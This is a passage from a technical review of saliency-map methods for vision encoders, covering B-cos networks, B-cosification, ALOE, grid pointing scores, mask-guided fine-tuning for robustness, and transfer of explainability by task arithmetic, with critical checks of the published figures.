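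For any one image, every cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The other parts of the network fit the same form. A ReLU multiplies each value by 0 or 1, and attention takes weighted sums once it has computed its weights. Multiplying all these matrices together gives

$$y(x)=W_L(x)\cdots W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x,\qquad s_c(x)=\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i .$$

The map shows the terms $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, which add up to the class score. B-cos networks have no biases inside their layers, because a bias would add an amount that belongs to no pixel. A probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ trained on such an encoder has the score $w^{\top}W(x)\,x+b$, in which only $b$ is not assigned to any pixel. This follows from algebra and doesn't depend on what the network learned from ImageNet, so it holds whether the image shows a sparrow or is a chest X-ray.

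### What an exact decomposition does not guarantee

Because $W(x)$ changes with the image, the map need not predict how removing a pixel changes the output. For example, suppose a single B-cos unit with $B=2$ and weights $(1,0)$ receives an object pixel of 3 and a background pixel of 4. The cosine is 3/5, so the output is $0.6\times3=1.8$, and the map assigns all of it to the object. If we set the background pixel to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3. The background pixel was therefore lowering the output by 1.2, even though the map gave it a contribution of zero.

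Other maps of the same unit can be just as exact. The unit's gradient is $(0.984,-0.288)$, and multiplying it by the pixel values gives contributions of 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8. The two maps differ on whether the background matters.

An exact map can still be hard to read. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that an ordinary ReLU network already computes $W(x)\,x+b(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the gradient and $b(x)$ collects the effects of the biases. Without biases, $W(x)\,x$ equals the output exactly, yet the maps are often hard to interpret. B-cos maps look like objects because the weights align with the inputs.

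The highlighted region also doesn't have to be the object. If a goldfinch probe relies on thistles, a correct map highlights the thistles. Localisation also depends on the probe. Gairola and colleagues' B-cos ResNet-50 did far better in the grid test after they changed only the probe's loss, although the same algebra applied to both probes.

### The grid pointing game

That grid test, the grid pointing game, is also the main measure of explanations for converted encoders. The tester builds each grid only from images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence on their own. For each class $i$ in the grid, the share of positive saliency in the matching cell is

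$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell}_i}A_i^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in \text{cell}_j}A_i^+(p)},\qquad A_i^+(p)=\max(A_i(p),0),$$

where $A_i(p)$ is the value at pixel $p$ of the map for class $i$. The final score is the average over cells and grids. On a three-by-three grid, a uniform map gets 11%.

The game requires only class labels, not object outlines, so it is easy to run on a new dataset. But anything the map marks inside the correct cell counts as a success. A map that marks only the thistles in the goldfinch's cell gets 100%, so a high score shows that the map separates classes, but not that it separates a bird from its background. The game also uses only confidently classified images, which leaves out the cases where a user would most need an explanation.

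### B-cosification

Arya and colleagues observed that a conventional network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$, apart from its biases and a few implementation details. To show maps in colour, B-cos networks take six colour channels, $(r,g,b,1-r,1-g,1-b)$, instead of three. After the usual normalisation, the three new channels are the negatives of the old ones. They therefore halve the first layer's weights for the old channels and use the negatives of those halved weights for the new ones, which leaves the output unchanged. (Normalisation also means that a pixel of exactly the average colour enters the network as zero and so contributes nothing, even if it is part of the beak.) They then set $B$ to 2, delete the biases and fine-tune the network with labels for up to 90 passes over ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

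For a ResNet-18, this conversion raised the three-by-three grid score from 21.4% to 87.6% and accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5%. The grid score reached only 33.9% with $B=1$ and 47.2% with the biases left in, so both changes were necessary. In a ResNet-50, however, keeping the biases made almost no difference to the grid score (92.6% against 92.7%), though the contributions then no longer add up to the network's output score. A network can therefore have either exact contributions or good localisation without the other.

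Accuracy is a poor guide to the grid score. When Arya and colleagues used a standard normalisation layer, which reintroduces a kind of bias by subtracting an average, the ResNet-18's grid score fell from 86.8% to 28.8%, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Changing the order of the last two operations cut the grid score to 63.8% and left accuracy at 71.5%.

They also converted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, without labels, by training it to reproduce the original's image embeddings. After training on ImageNet, the converted model had a zero-shot accuracy of 59% on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the original, but its accuracy fell from 54% to 37% on cars and from 17% to 11% on aircraft. Linear probe accuracy fell proportionally less, from 80% to 71% on cars and from 42% to 36% on aircraft.

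Two of the 29 probe datasets are medical. Accuracy stayed at 82% on lymph-node tissue and 76% on retinal photographs. Every model in the retinal comparison scored 75% or 76%, though, so that test barely distinguishes good encoders from bad ones. Arya and colleagues report no explanation scores for these probes.

They did score zero-shot maps on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs they had not used for tuning. The converted model's maps placed a larger share of their energy on the labelled objects than Grad-CAM maps of the original CLIP did. This tests the explanations on a new dataset, although its subjects, such as sheep, buses and cats, are familiar.

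The best VOC results need more caution. Arya and colleagues obtained them by weighting each region's vector $v_i$ by $\cos^p(t,v_i)$, its cosine similarity to the caption embedding $t$ raised to the power $p$. As $p$ grows, the weight concentrates on the regions that best match the caption. Part of the gain therefore comes from explaining this reweighted similarity rather than the score that zero-shot classification uses.

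### ALOE: copying a frozen teacher

B-cosification worked less well on the large vision transformers that most people now use. Maser, Gairola and colleagues, in *Align Once to Explain*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, introduced a method called ALOE for them. They freeze the original encoder as a teacher and make a B-cos copy of it, the student. They then train the student on unlabelled photographs to produce the same internal vectors as the teacher. For one image, the loss is

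$$\mathcal L=\big[1-\cos(E_S,E_T)\big]+\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{n_\ell}\big[1-\cos(h^{\ell}_{S,t},h^{\ell}_{T,t})\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} .$$

$E_S$ and $E_T$ are the final embeddings of the student and the teacher, and $h^{\ell}_{S,t}$ and $h^{\ell}_{T,t}$ are their vectors for patch or special token $t$ after block $\ell$. The sum covers three depths in the network, at one third, two thirds and the end. The last term keeps the student's weight matrices about as large as the teacher's.

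Like AFT, ALOE pulls embeddings towards the original ones and needs no labels. It uses no adversarial images, because the architecture is supposed to produce the cleaner maps.

For SigLIP2, a more recent relative of CLIP, matching the intermediate layers at the three depths as well as the final embeddings raised average probe accuracy from 75.51% to 85.42%. Using more data helped much less. An encoder aligned on 150,000 photographs reached 83.33% on ImageNet, compared with 83.80% for one aligned on all 15 million.

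For transformers, the pixel contributions also may not add up exactly to the score. The conversion does not change the position embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each patch's position, and it keeps special tokens that correspond to no patch. Any contribution these vectors make to the score comes from outside the pixels. Maser and colleagues call the decomposition exact but do not report the size of this contribution.

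### Probe accuracy on ten datasets

The supplement to *ALign Once to Explain* gives the accuracy of linear probes on ten datasets. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for the ViT-B/16 version of DINOv3, a large encoder trained on images without labels. The average covers all ten datasets.

| Dataset | Teacher | ALOE | B-cosification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.36 | 84.04 | 73.64 |
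| Flowers | 99.74 | 99.74 | 82.68 |
| Cars | 94.48 | 94.49 | 50.90 |
| Aircraft | 80.25 | 79.95 | 41.67 |
| DTD (textures) | 84.26 | 83.65 | 68.02 |
| Average of ten | 90.23 | 90.01 | 70.71 |

ALOE keeps nearly all of the teacher's accuracy, including on the fine-grained datasets where AFT's zero-shot accuracy fell sharply. The main paper's table for the same encoders is less favourable to ALOE. It gives averages of 90.25% for the teacher, 89.50% for ALOE and 73.68% for B-cosification, and Aircraft accuracies of 80.29%, 77.15% and 44.32%. Maser and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tables. ALOE outperforms B-cosification in both, but its loss on Aircraft is 0.3 points in one and about 3 in the other.

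The comparison also puts B-cosification at a disadvantage. Its inventors gave no recipe for encoders like DINOv3, so Maser and colleagues fine-tuned the converted encoder with ImageNet labels. That kind of training can easily discard features that distinguish two kinds of aircraft but not two ImageNet classes, so some of the 19-point gap probably comes from training with labels rather than from a weakness in the conversion itself.

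The ALOE version has similar probe accuracy to DINOv3 but matches points less precisely. When Maser and colleagues matched points between two views of the same indoor scene, DINOv3 placed 35.90% of them within five pixels of the right position, and the ALOE version placed 26.53%. Classification probes don't detect this loss of spatial detail, which could matter for an explanation map that has to separate a bird's bill from its eye.

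### How much better the maps are

On two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, ALOE's own maps scored 82.69% for DINOv3. The best map of the teacher, from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers called AttnLRP, scored 62.02%. Three other methods scored between 33.69% and 36.24% on the teacher, not far above the 25% that a uniform map would score. With SigLIP2, the score rose from 54.43% to 81.04%.

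These comparisons change both the encoder and the method of drawing the map. Maser and colleagues separated the two effects by also applying the ordinary methods to the ALOE encoders. Integrated gradients and two attention-based methods gained up to about 30 points, while AttnLRP did not improve overall. Its score appears to have risen by 7.7 points on the small DINOv3 encoder, stayed almost level on the base one, and fallen by 4.3 points on the large one.

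The method that worked best on the teacher found the right cell about as often after the conversion as before. AFT showed the same pattern, with large gains for weak methods and almost none for Grad-ECLIP. The simplest interpretation of both results is that tuning made the encoder easier to explain rather than changing the evidence it uses.

The deletion test also gives mixed results. Maser and colleagues removed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, starting with those that each map ranked highest. The predicted class's probability fell faster with ALOE's maps than with those from AttnLRP or integrated gradients. But LIME did best on SigLIP2. LIME hides random parts of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the score, so it measures something close to what the deletion test measures.

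The comparison seems to test ALOE's maps on the converted encoder and the other maps on the teacher. If so, a steeper curve could also mean that the converted encoder is more sensitive to missing blocks. Random deletion curves for each encoder would show whether it is.

In an online study with 41 participants, people preferred ALOE's maps to those of other methods. Each participant saw 50 photographs, each shown with the predicted class and two maps made by different methods, and chose the map that better helped them understand the prediction. From these choices, Maser and colleagues estimated that people would choose ALOE's map over one from integrated gradients 63.5% of the time, over one from AttnLRP 70.2% of the time, and over one from LIME 85.3% of the time.

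LIME came last in this comparison, which used DINOv3, although it did best in the deletion test on SigLIP2. Integrated gradients came second, despite locating the correct cell far less well than AttnLRP. The participants had no way to check what the model had used, so their choices measure how plausible they found the explanations.

Maser and colleagues also show that ALOE's maps spread over the background for some photographs, including ones of a pineapple, a missile and a disc brake. They suggest that these maps may reveal shortcuts in the network rather than failures of explanation, because the maps follow from the network's own computation. They may well be right, but the two-pixel example shows why this needs testing. One test would be to replace the background behind the pineapple and measure the change in score.

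### Accuracy transferred, but nobody scored the explanations

Maser and colleagues write in a caption in the main paper that the trend "also holds across diverse datasets" and refer to the table of probe results, but that table contains only accuracy. They report no explanation score for any of the nine datasets other than ImageNet, none of which is medical, so their results do not show whether the improvement in the maps transfers.

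The algebra applies to a probe on Aircraft, so its map will split the score into contributions in the same way. It is not yet known whether the map would place those contributions on the right aircraft, but the grid game could test this with the dataset's existing labels. A grid of four similar airliners would be a much harder test than a grid of unrelated ImageNet objects, because a map that marks anything shaped like an aircraft would score only about 25%.

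The only other evidence on explanations outside ImageNet consists of example images. Maser and colleagues connected a converted SigLIP2 encoder to a language model that describes photographs, and drew relevance maps for individual words. Some maps marked the right object, while others did not match the word. Maser and colleagues suggest that the mismatches could come from shortcuts, the language model's use of its earlier words, or unfaithful relevance maps.

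### Do more accurate encoders have more understandable features?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders that do well on many datasets have learned features that people can understand. If so, accuracy could replace the missing explanation scores. They tested six vision transformers, which were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and two trained on labels.

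They used sparse autoencoders to break each encoder's patch vectors into thousands of features, of which only 38 are active at a time. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they took the three features that contributed most to a linear probe's prediction. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps of where it was active, and then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

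On a scale where 50 is chance, the label-trained ViT-B scored 86 for clicks. The four newer encoders of similar size scored between 71 and 79.7, although they classify ImageNet more accurately. Across the six models, click scores had a rank correlation of −0.48 ($p=0.33$) with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 ($p=0.27$) with accuracy in dividing a scene into labelled regions.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely unrelated. Six models are too few to establish that, because their p-values imply that a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant. Their results are compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship, but they don't support the idea that more accurate models have more understandable features.

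The concentration of a feature's activity in a small part of the image did predict the click scores, with a correlation of 0.91. Concentration was measured with the same type of heat map used to score the clicks, which could inflate this figure. But concentration also predicted how closely written descriptions matched a feature's images (0.99) and how much different people's descriptions agreed (0.82).

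Two other results are relevant to localisation scores and user preferences. The overlap between the regions important to a model and those people attend to had almost no relation to the click scores (0.14), so a model can use the right part of the picture through features that people cannot understand. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which had the lowest click scores.

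The study tested features rather than saliency maps and did not include B-cos encoders. DINOv3, one of ALOE's teachers, scored 79.6. Because ALOE trains the student to reproduce the teacher's patch vectors, the student's features are probably about as hard to understand as the teacher's, even if the student's maps show more clearly where those features come from.

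## Training a model to use the object and not the background

AFT and ALOE use no information about where the object is in a picture. Another approach gives each training image a mask that separates the object from the background, and adds a penalty to the loss when the saliency map falls in the wrong place. Localisation scores improve after such training, as expected, because it optimises almost exactly what they measure. The more ambitious aim is to stop the model from relying on backgrounds, which researchers test by measuring accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds.

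*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) sets out the general form. Each example has an image $x$, a label $y$ and a mask $m$ that is nonzero on the pixels a person considers irrelevant. A typical loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(m_i\,M_i(x)\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is a saliency map of the model in training. Because $M$ depends on the model's weights, training can adjust the weights to make the irrelevant pixels less salient.

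### Relevance on the object, confidence in the answer

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, turned this idea into a short fine-tuning step for vision transformers already trained to classify ImageNet. In one of their examples, a transformer labelled a school bus as a snowplough because of the snow around it.

Their map combines the network's attention weights with gradients. In each attention layer, a matrix $A$ records how much each patch draws on every other patch. They multiply each weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to it, set negative products to zero, and average over the layer's parallel attention heads to get $\bar A$. Starting from the identity matrix, they then update a relevance matrix layer by layer:

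$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R .$$

The final map is the row of $R$ for the classification token, the vector from which the network computes its answer. Write $R_i$ for the relevance of patch $i$ in that row, $n$ for the number of patches, and $\hat c$ for the class that the model currently predicts. Leaving out a constant, the three terms of the loss are

$$L_{\text{bg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}}R_i^2,\qquad L_{\text{fg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{object}}(1-R_i)^2,\qquad L_{\text{conf}}=-\log p_{\hat c}(x),$$

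and the total is $0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}}+0.3L_{\text{fg}})+0.2L_{\text{conf}}$.

The first term pushes background relevance towards 0, and the second pushes object relevance towards 1. Chefer and colleagues gave the second term a much smaller weight because a model should still be able to focus on particular parts of the object. The third term raises the probability of the class the model already predicts, even if that class is wrong, so it needs no label. Chefer and colleagues report that without such a term, the maps come to resemble the outlines but accuracy drops sharply.

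Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and ran for 50 passes. The object outlines came either from people or from TokenCut, which locates objects automatically using a transformer trained without labels. The learning rate for each model was generally the highest that lowered validation accuracy by no more than two or three points.

### Results on shifted versions of ImageNet

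ImageNet-v2 is a new test set collected in the same way as the original. The other sets differ more from the original. ImageNet-A holds photographs that standard ImageNet models get wrong, ObjectNet varies backgrounds, viewpoints and poses, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures. SI-Score is a synthetic set that varies an object's location, rotation and size.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after tuning with human outlines. The first column is an average over seven transformers. The other two columns are averages over three of those transformers, one for the 500 classes used for tuning and one for the remaining classes.

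| Test set | All classes | Tuned classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-v2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.8 | +6.4 | +6.7 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| SI-Score, location | +3.6 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| SI-Score, rotation | +5.2 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| SI-Score, size | +4.3 | +3.3 | +5.3 |

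For ViT-B, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet. Repeating the experiment with three random choices of the 500 classes gave similar results. The maps also improved, with ViT-B's mask overlap rising from 58.3% to 65.8% on ImageNet photographs. Automatic outlines worked as well as human ones.

The gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were about as large for the classes left out of the tuning as for the 500 classes used in it, so the models learned something more general than what those 500 kinds of object look like. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, the average drop in accuracy came entirely from the left-out classes. The models had also seen those classes before the tuning, because they had all been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

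The averages hide large differences between classes. Chefer and colleagues found that small objects often benefited, while objects that sit in the background or need context often suffered. Pool tables, for example, did badly on ImageNet-A, where other objects tend to occupy the foreground. On ImageNet-v2, the miniature poodle was one of the two most harmed classes, and the tuned model sometimes labelled it a toy poodle. The two breeds differ mainly in size, and a photograph shows size mostly through the surroundings. Training a model to ignore the background may therefore remove evidence it needs to tell similar classes apart.

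### Concepts instead of whole objects

An outline gives every part of a bird equal weight. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) replaces the outline with a mask of concepts that should help identify the class, such as "long beak" and "wings". The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts for each class. GroundedSAM, a system that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches the images for them.

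A check on 30 images per class discards concepts that GroundedSAM finds in fewer than 15% of them. For 500 classes, this left 1,852 concepts, or fewer than four per class. The mask $S$ for a training image is the union of all the concept regions found in it. With $\Phi_p$ for the relevance at position $p$, scaled between 0 and 1, the two map terms are

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p,\qquad L_{\text{other}}=-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p).$$

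The relevance comes from AttnLRP, which gave the best maps of ALOE's teachers. The confidence term, the 1,500 images and the use of half the classes follow the 2022 method.

Concepts need not be part of the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that a branch can help identify a lorikeet and that water can help identify a duck. This makes the method more flexible, but it could also let the model keep relying on the background, so that it might not recognize a duck on a lawn.

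They tested four models on five out-of-distribution benchmarks: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and SI-Score. For two of these benchmarks, the table shows accuracy before and after tuning, taken from the paper's breakdown by class. It also shows the overlap between saliency maps and object masks. All figures are percentages. DINOv2 here is a version tuned for classification, and ConvNeXt-V2 is a convolutional network.

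| Model | ImageNet-A, tuned classes | ImageNet-A, other classes | ObjectNet, tuned classes | ObjectNet, other classes | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 14.86 → 22.95 | 17.20 → 25.43 | 36.03 → 43.51 | 34.33 → 41.01 | 62.91 → 68.23 |
| DINOv2 | 24.10 → 31.45 | 21.42 → 29.08 | 38.58 → 44.01 | 41.38 → 47.24 | 60.35 → 70.84 |
| DeiT-III | 24.57 → 30.55 | 20.96 → 28.63 | 38.38 → 43.55 | 40.88 → 47.73 | 60.45 → 72.91 |
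| ConvNeXt-V2 | 25.32 → 33.12 | 22.68 → 31.04 | 39.81 → 45.96 | 42.61 → 49.17 | 62.64 → 74.21 |

On the classes left out of tuning, the average gain was 7.98 points on ImageNet-A and 6.49 on ObjectNet, but only 2.52 on ImageNet-R and 0.83 on sketches. On SI-Score, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 34.26% to 39.15% for changes of location, from 40.26% to 52.15% for rotation and from 55.26% to 63.15% for size.

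Elisha and colleagues claim that the maps align better with object parts, but they scored the maps against masks of whole objects. The only support for the claim about parts is example pictures, such as one where a bird's beak and wings are highlighted after tuning. The overlap scores may be slight evidence against the claim. The paper reports that the selected concepts covered only about 35% of the relevant region, and a map limited to so little of the object would overlap poorly with its full outline.

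They also compared concept masks with whole-object masks under the same loss. With ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.09% before tuning to 26.05% with concept masks and 24.12% with object masks. On ObjectNet, it rose from 35.12% to 42.29% and 41.70%, respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from separating the object from the background, and the finer concept masks added little.

### Conflicts between the published figures

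These results need checking before anyone relies on them. In the main results, the tuned ViT-B reaches 54.28% on ObjectNet. In the breakdown by class, it reaches 43.51% on the tuned classes and 41.01% on the others, but overall accuracy should lie between those two numbers. ImageNet-R has the same problem, with 48.47% overall but 35.53% and 37.04% for the two halves of the classes. In the comparison of loss terms, concept-guided tuning reaches 24.11% on ImageNet-A instead of 26.05%, and the lower figure would erase its advantage over object masks.

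Some figures also match the 2022 paper too closely. When truncated to one decimal place, all 24 accuracies for the untuned ConvNeXt-V2 in the breakdown equal those that Chefer and colleagues reported for a vision transformer. Ten of the twelve accuracies for ViT-B on the tuned classes after concept-guided tuning equal the 2022 paper's results for its own method. Two different networks or training methods would not agree this closely by chance, so figures from the earlier paper may have ended up in the new tables by mistake.

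Elisha and colleagues have released their code, so others can rerun the experiments. Until someone does, the 2022 results are the more dependable evidence that this kind of training improves accuracy under shift, even though the method has changed since then.

### What a gain in accuracy can show

Higher accuracy on shifted images is better evidence than a cleaner map that a model relies less on backgrounds. A map can change while every prediction stays the same, as Gairola and colleagues showed with probes they constructed. Accuracy can rise only if some predictions change, and if the backgrounds in the new images mislead the model, relying less on them is one way to classify more images correctly.

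But it is not the only way. Suppose the score for the correct class is $a\,o+c\,b$, where $o$ is the evidence from the object and $b$ is the evidence from the background. The object gives $o=0.5$, a typical background gives $b=1$, and a misleading one gives $b=-1$. The model is right when the score is positive. The table compares an original model with two tuned versions.

| Model | Score, typical background | Score, misleading background | Reliance on background |
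|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($a=1$, $c=0.8$) | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Weaker background ($a=1$, $c=0.3$) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stronger object ($a=2$, $c=0.8$) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Both tuned models classify the difficult image correctly, but only one relies less on the background. Accuracy on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet alone cannot distinguish them. Testing the same object against both backgrounds reveals the difference, so tests with planted shortcuts are more direct.

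The gains were much smaller on art and sketches than on photographs, which gives some support to the background explanation. Chefer and colleagues point out that art and sketches often have a plain background or none. A general improvement in recognising objects should have helped with sketches as well. This evidence isn't decisive, because recognising a sketch also requires a model to cope without colour and texture, which tuning on photographs may not teach.

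Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that training with masks improved accuracy under shift. But how well a model generalised did not correspond strongly to how far the training had moved its saliency towards the features that experts had marked. If the masks had improved accuracy by redirecting the model to those features, the models whose saliency moved furthest towards them should have generalised best. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. For example, a model might fail because of contrast or texture, which can affect both the object and the background.

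### No one tried random masks

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the content of the masks. Any penalty on the maps restricts the model and could act as ordinary regularisation. Extra data is a less likely explanation in the 2022 experiments, since the 1,500 images came from ImageNet, which the models had already been trained on. The masks do add information, though, and in the 2026 method this includes some of what GPT-4o-mini and GroundedSAM learned from far larger datasets.

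The obvious control is to repeat the tuning with masks that carry no information about the object, such as masks taken from other images. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so a borrowed mask would often still cover part of the right object. A second run with inverted masks, which reward relevance on the background, would therefore also be useful. Neither Chefer and colleagues nor Elisha and colleagues report a run with random, borrowed or inverted masks.

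Their other comparisons only partly fill the gap. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, when Chefer and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time.

| Training | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 35.1 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| All three terms | 24.1 | 42.2 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| No background term | 19.1 | 39.7 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
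| No object term | 24.1 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| No confidence term | 17.9 | 37.6 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

The background term matters, especially for DeiT-B on ImageNet-A, where almost all the gain disappears without it. But for ViT-B, removing the confidence term, which contains no information about location, did more damage than removing the background term. Chefer and colleagues did not train with the confidence term alone, so its separate contribution is unknown.

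Two older methods that used the same human outlines raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A to only 17.5% and 18.9%. Both penalise simple gradients on the background and use the true labels. Further training on these images is therefore less likely to explain the newer method's gain by itself, although the older methods were hard to tune.

Imperfect masks seem to work fairly well. When Elisha and colleagues relaxed their checks and let in more noisy concepts, ViT-B still scored 25.13% on ImageNet-A, against about 28% with the standard setting in the same tests. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that fixed masks, including some from the segmentation model SAM, improved results over training without an explanation loss, and that masks learned during training did better still. Either the method tolerates errors in the outlines, or part of its benefit doesn't depend on the outlines. Testing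 a random mask would help distinguish these two explanations.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) comes closest to testing a wrong mask. It uses small artificial images in which one rule about the corner pixels and another about the top-middle pixels each predict the label. When the model was penalised for using anything except the corners, it needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until there were enough examples. The choice of pixels therefore matters in this simple case, and masking useful evidence can reduce accuracy. This doesn't establish how much of the gain on ImageNet-A comes from the masks.

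### Whether a new probe inherits the change

The 2022 method computes its relevance map by multiplying attention weights by derivatives of a class score. Training can reduce the background's relevance by shrinking either factor. If the classification token pays less attention to background patches, the change affects every probe on the encoder. If only the derivatives shrink, a new probe with different weights may depend on the background again.

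In their supplement, Chefer and colleagues replaced their map with attention rollout, which leaves out the derivatives. ViT-B reached 23.4% on ImageNet-A, close to the 24.1% with the full map, but DeiT-B reached only 14.4%, compared with 17.2%. For ViT-B, at least, changing the attention seems to be enough to produce most of the gain.

A model can attend to the object and still rely on the background, because patches exchange information in every layer. By the last layer, a patch on the goldfinch may contain information about the thistle beside it. The accuracy gain also depends only loosely on the quality of the map. Chefer and colleagues consider attention-only maps such as rollout unfaithful, yet training with rollout improved ViT-B almost as much.

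### Labels that the shifted test sets leave out

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet change the appearance of pictures but test labels that the models learned from ImageNet. They don't show what would happen to a probe trained on 200 bird species or on X-rays. Chefer and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour test, which classifies an image by the labels of the closest embeddings, on datasets with classes outside ImageNet. This test measures how well the embeddings separate new classes, but it doesn't measure whether they rely on the object or the background to do so.

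For fine-grained recognition, a mask of the whole bird doesn't train the model to favor the beak over the tail. Concept masks could help, but Elisha and colleagues report that GroundedSAM is less likely to find parts that cover less than 2% of the image, such as the beak of a distant bird.

They warn that the language model's concepts may be imprecise or incomplete for medical and satellite images, and recommend concept lists from experts. Training with lesion outlines drawn by experts avoids that problem, but some diagnoses depend on more than the marked structure. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with that of the chest, so penalizing a model for using anything outside the heart would discourage a comparison the diagnosis requires.

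## Moving explanation ability between datasets by adding weight differences

Training with masks requires masks for each dataset, so a bird project or a clinic would have to pay for its own. In *Transferring Visual Explainability of Self-Explaining Models to Prediction-Only Models without Additional Training*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026) try to supervise explanations on only one dataset. They teach CLIP to output saliency maps on that dataset, isolate the resulting weight changes, and add them to a CLIP model tuned only to classify another dataset. They aim to quickly produce maps that match a chosen reference, and don't try to change which features the classifier uses.

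### A second output for CLIP

CLIP's vision transformer produces a vector $v$ for the classification token and a vector $v_m$ for each patch $m$. Ordinary CLIP compares only $v$ with the caption embeddings $t_c$. Yoshikawa and colleagues compare the patch vectors with them too:

$$s_c=t_c^{\top}v,\qquad \phi_{m,c}=t_c^{\top}v_m .$$

The values $\phi_{m,c}$ form the map for class $c$, so one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its map. The main experiments use a ViT-B/32, which has only 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide.

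Training brings these patch values closer to a reference map. Kernel SHAP produces the reference map by hiding 500 random sets of patches, recording the classifier's output for each set, and fitting a linear model that gives each patch a share of the class score. The training loss combines the classification loss, with weight 0.8, and the squared difference between the two maps, with weight 0.2, after both maps are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Computing the reference maps and training on ImageNet, the main source dataset, takes about 100 hours on one graphics card.

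### The weight arithmetic

Adding and subtracting the weights of tuned models is called task arithmetic. Let $\theta^S_{\text{class}}$ be the weights after tuning on the source dataset for classification only, and $\theta^S_{\text{both}}$ the weights after tuning for classification and maps. Their difference is the explainability vector $\tau$, and the transfer adds a fraction of it to the target model:

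$$\tau=\theta^S_{\text{both}}-\theta^S_{\text{class}},\qquad \theta^T_{\text{new}}=\theta^T_{\text{class}}+0.7\,\tau .$$

With two weights instead of CLIP's many millions, the calculation could look like this.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Source, classification only | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Source, classification and maps | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Difference $\tau$ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
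| Target, classification only | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Target after adding $0.7\,\tau$ | 0.77 | 1.76 |

Subtracting the classification-only source model removes what the source model learned about ImageNet classes. When Yoshikawa and colleagues skipped this subtraction, the maps were about as good, but average accuracy on the targets was about 4 points lower. The models must also start from the same CLIP checkpoint, because otherwise weight 2 in one model may not have the same function as weight 2 in another.

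The addition can damage the target classifier. If tuning has brought the target's classification loss to a minimum, the loss near that point is roughly quadratic, and adding $0.7\,\tau$ raises it by

$$\tfrac12(0.7)^2\,\tau^{\top}H\tau ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Suppose the loss curves steeply along weight 1 (10) and gently along weight 2 (0.1). The increase is then 0.04. With the two curvatures swapped, it is 1.57. The same vector can therefore be harmless for one target and ruinous for another.

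The factor 0.7 is a compromise between map quality and accuracy. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* lists the burden of tuning such coefficients and poor reproducibility as reasons for the technique's limited practical success. Here the exact value matters little, since raising it to 1.0 improves the maps slightly and lowers average accuracy from 91.1% to 90.3%.

### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

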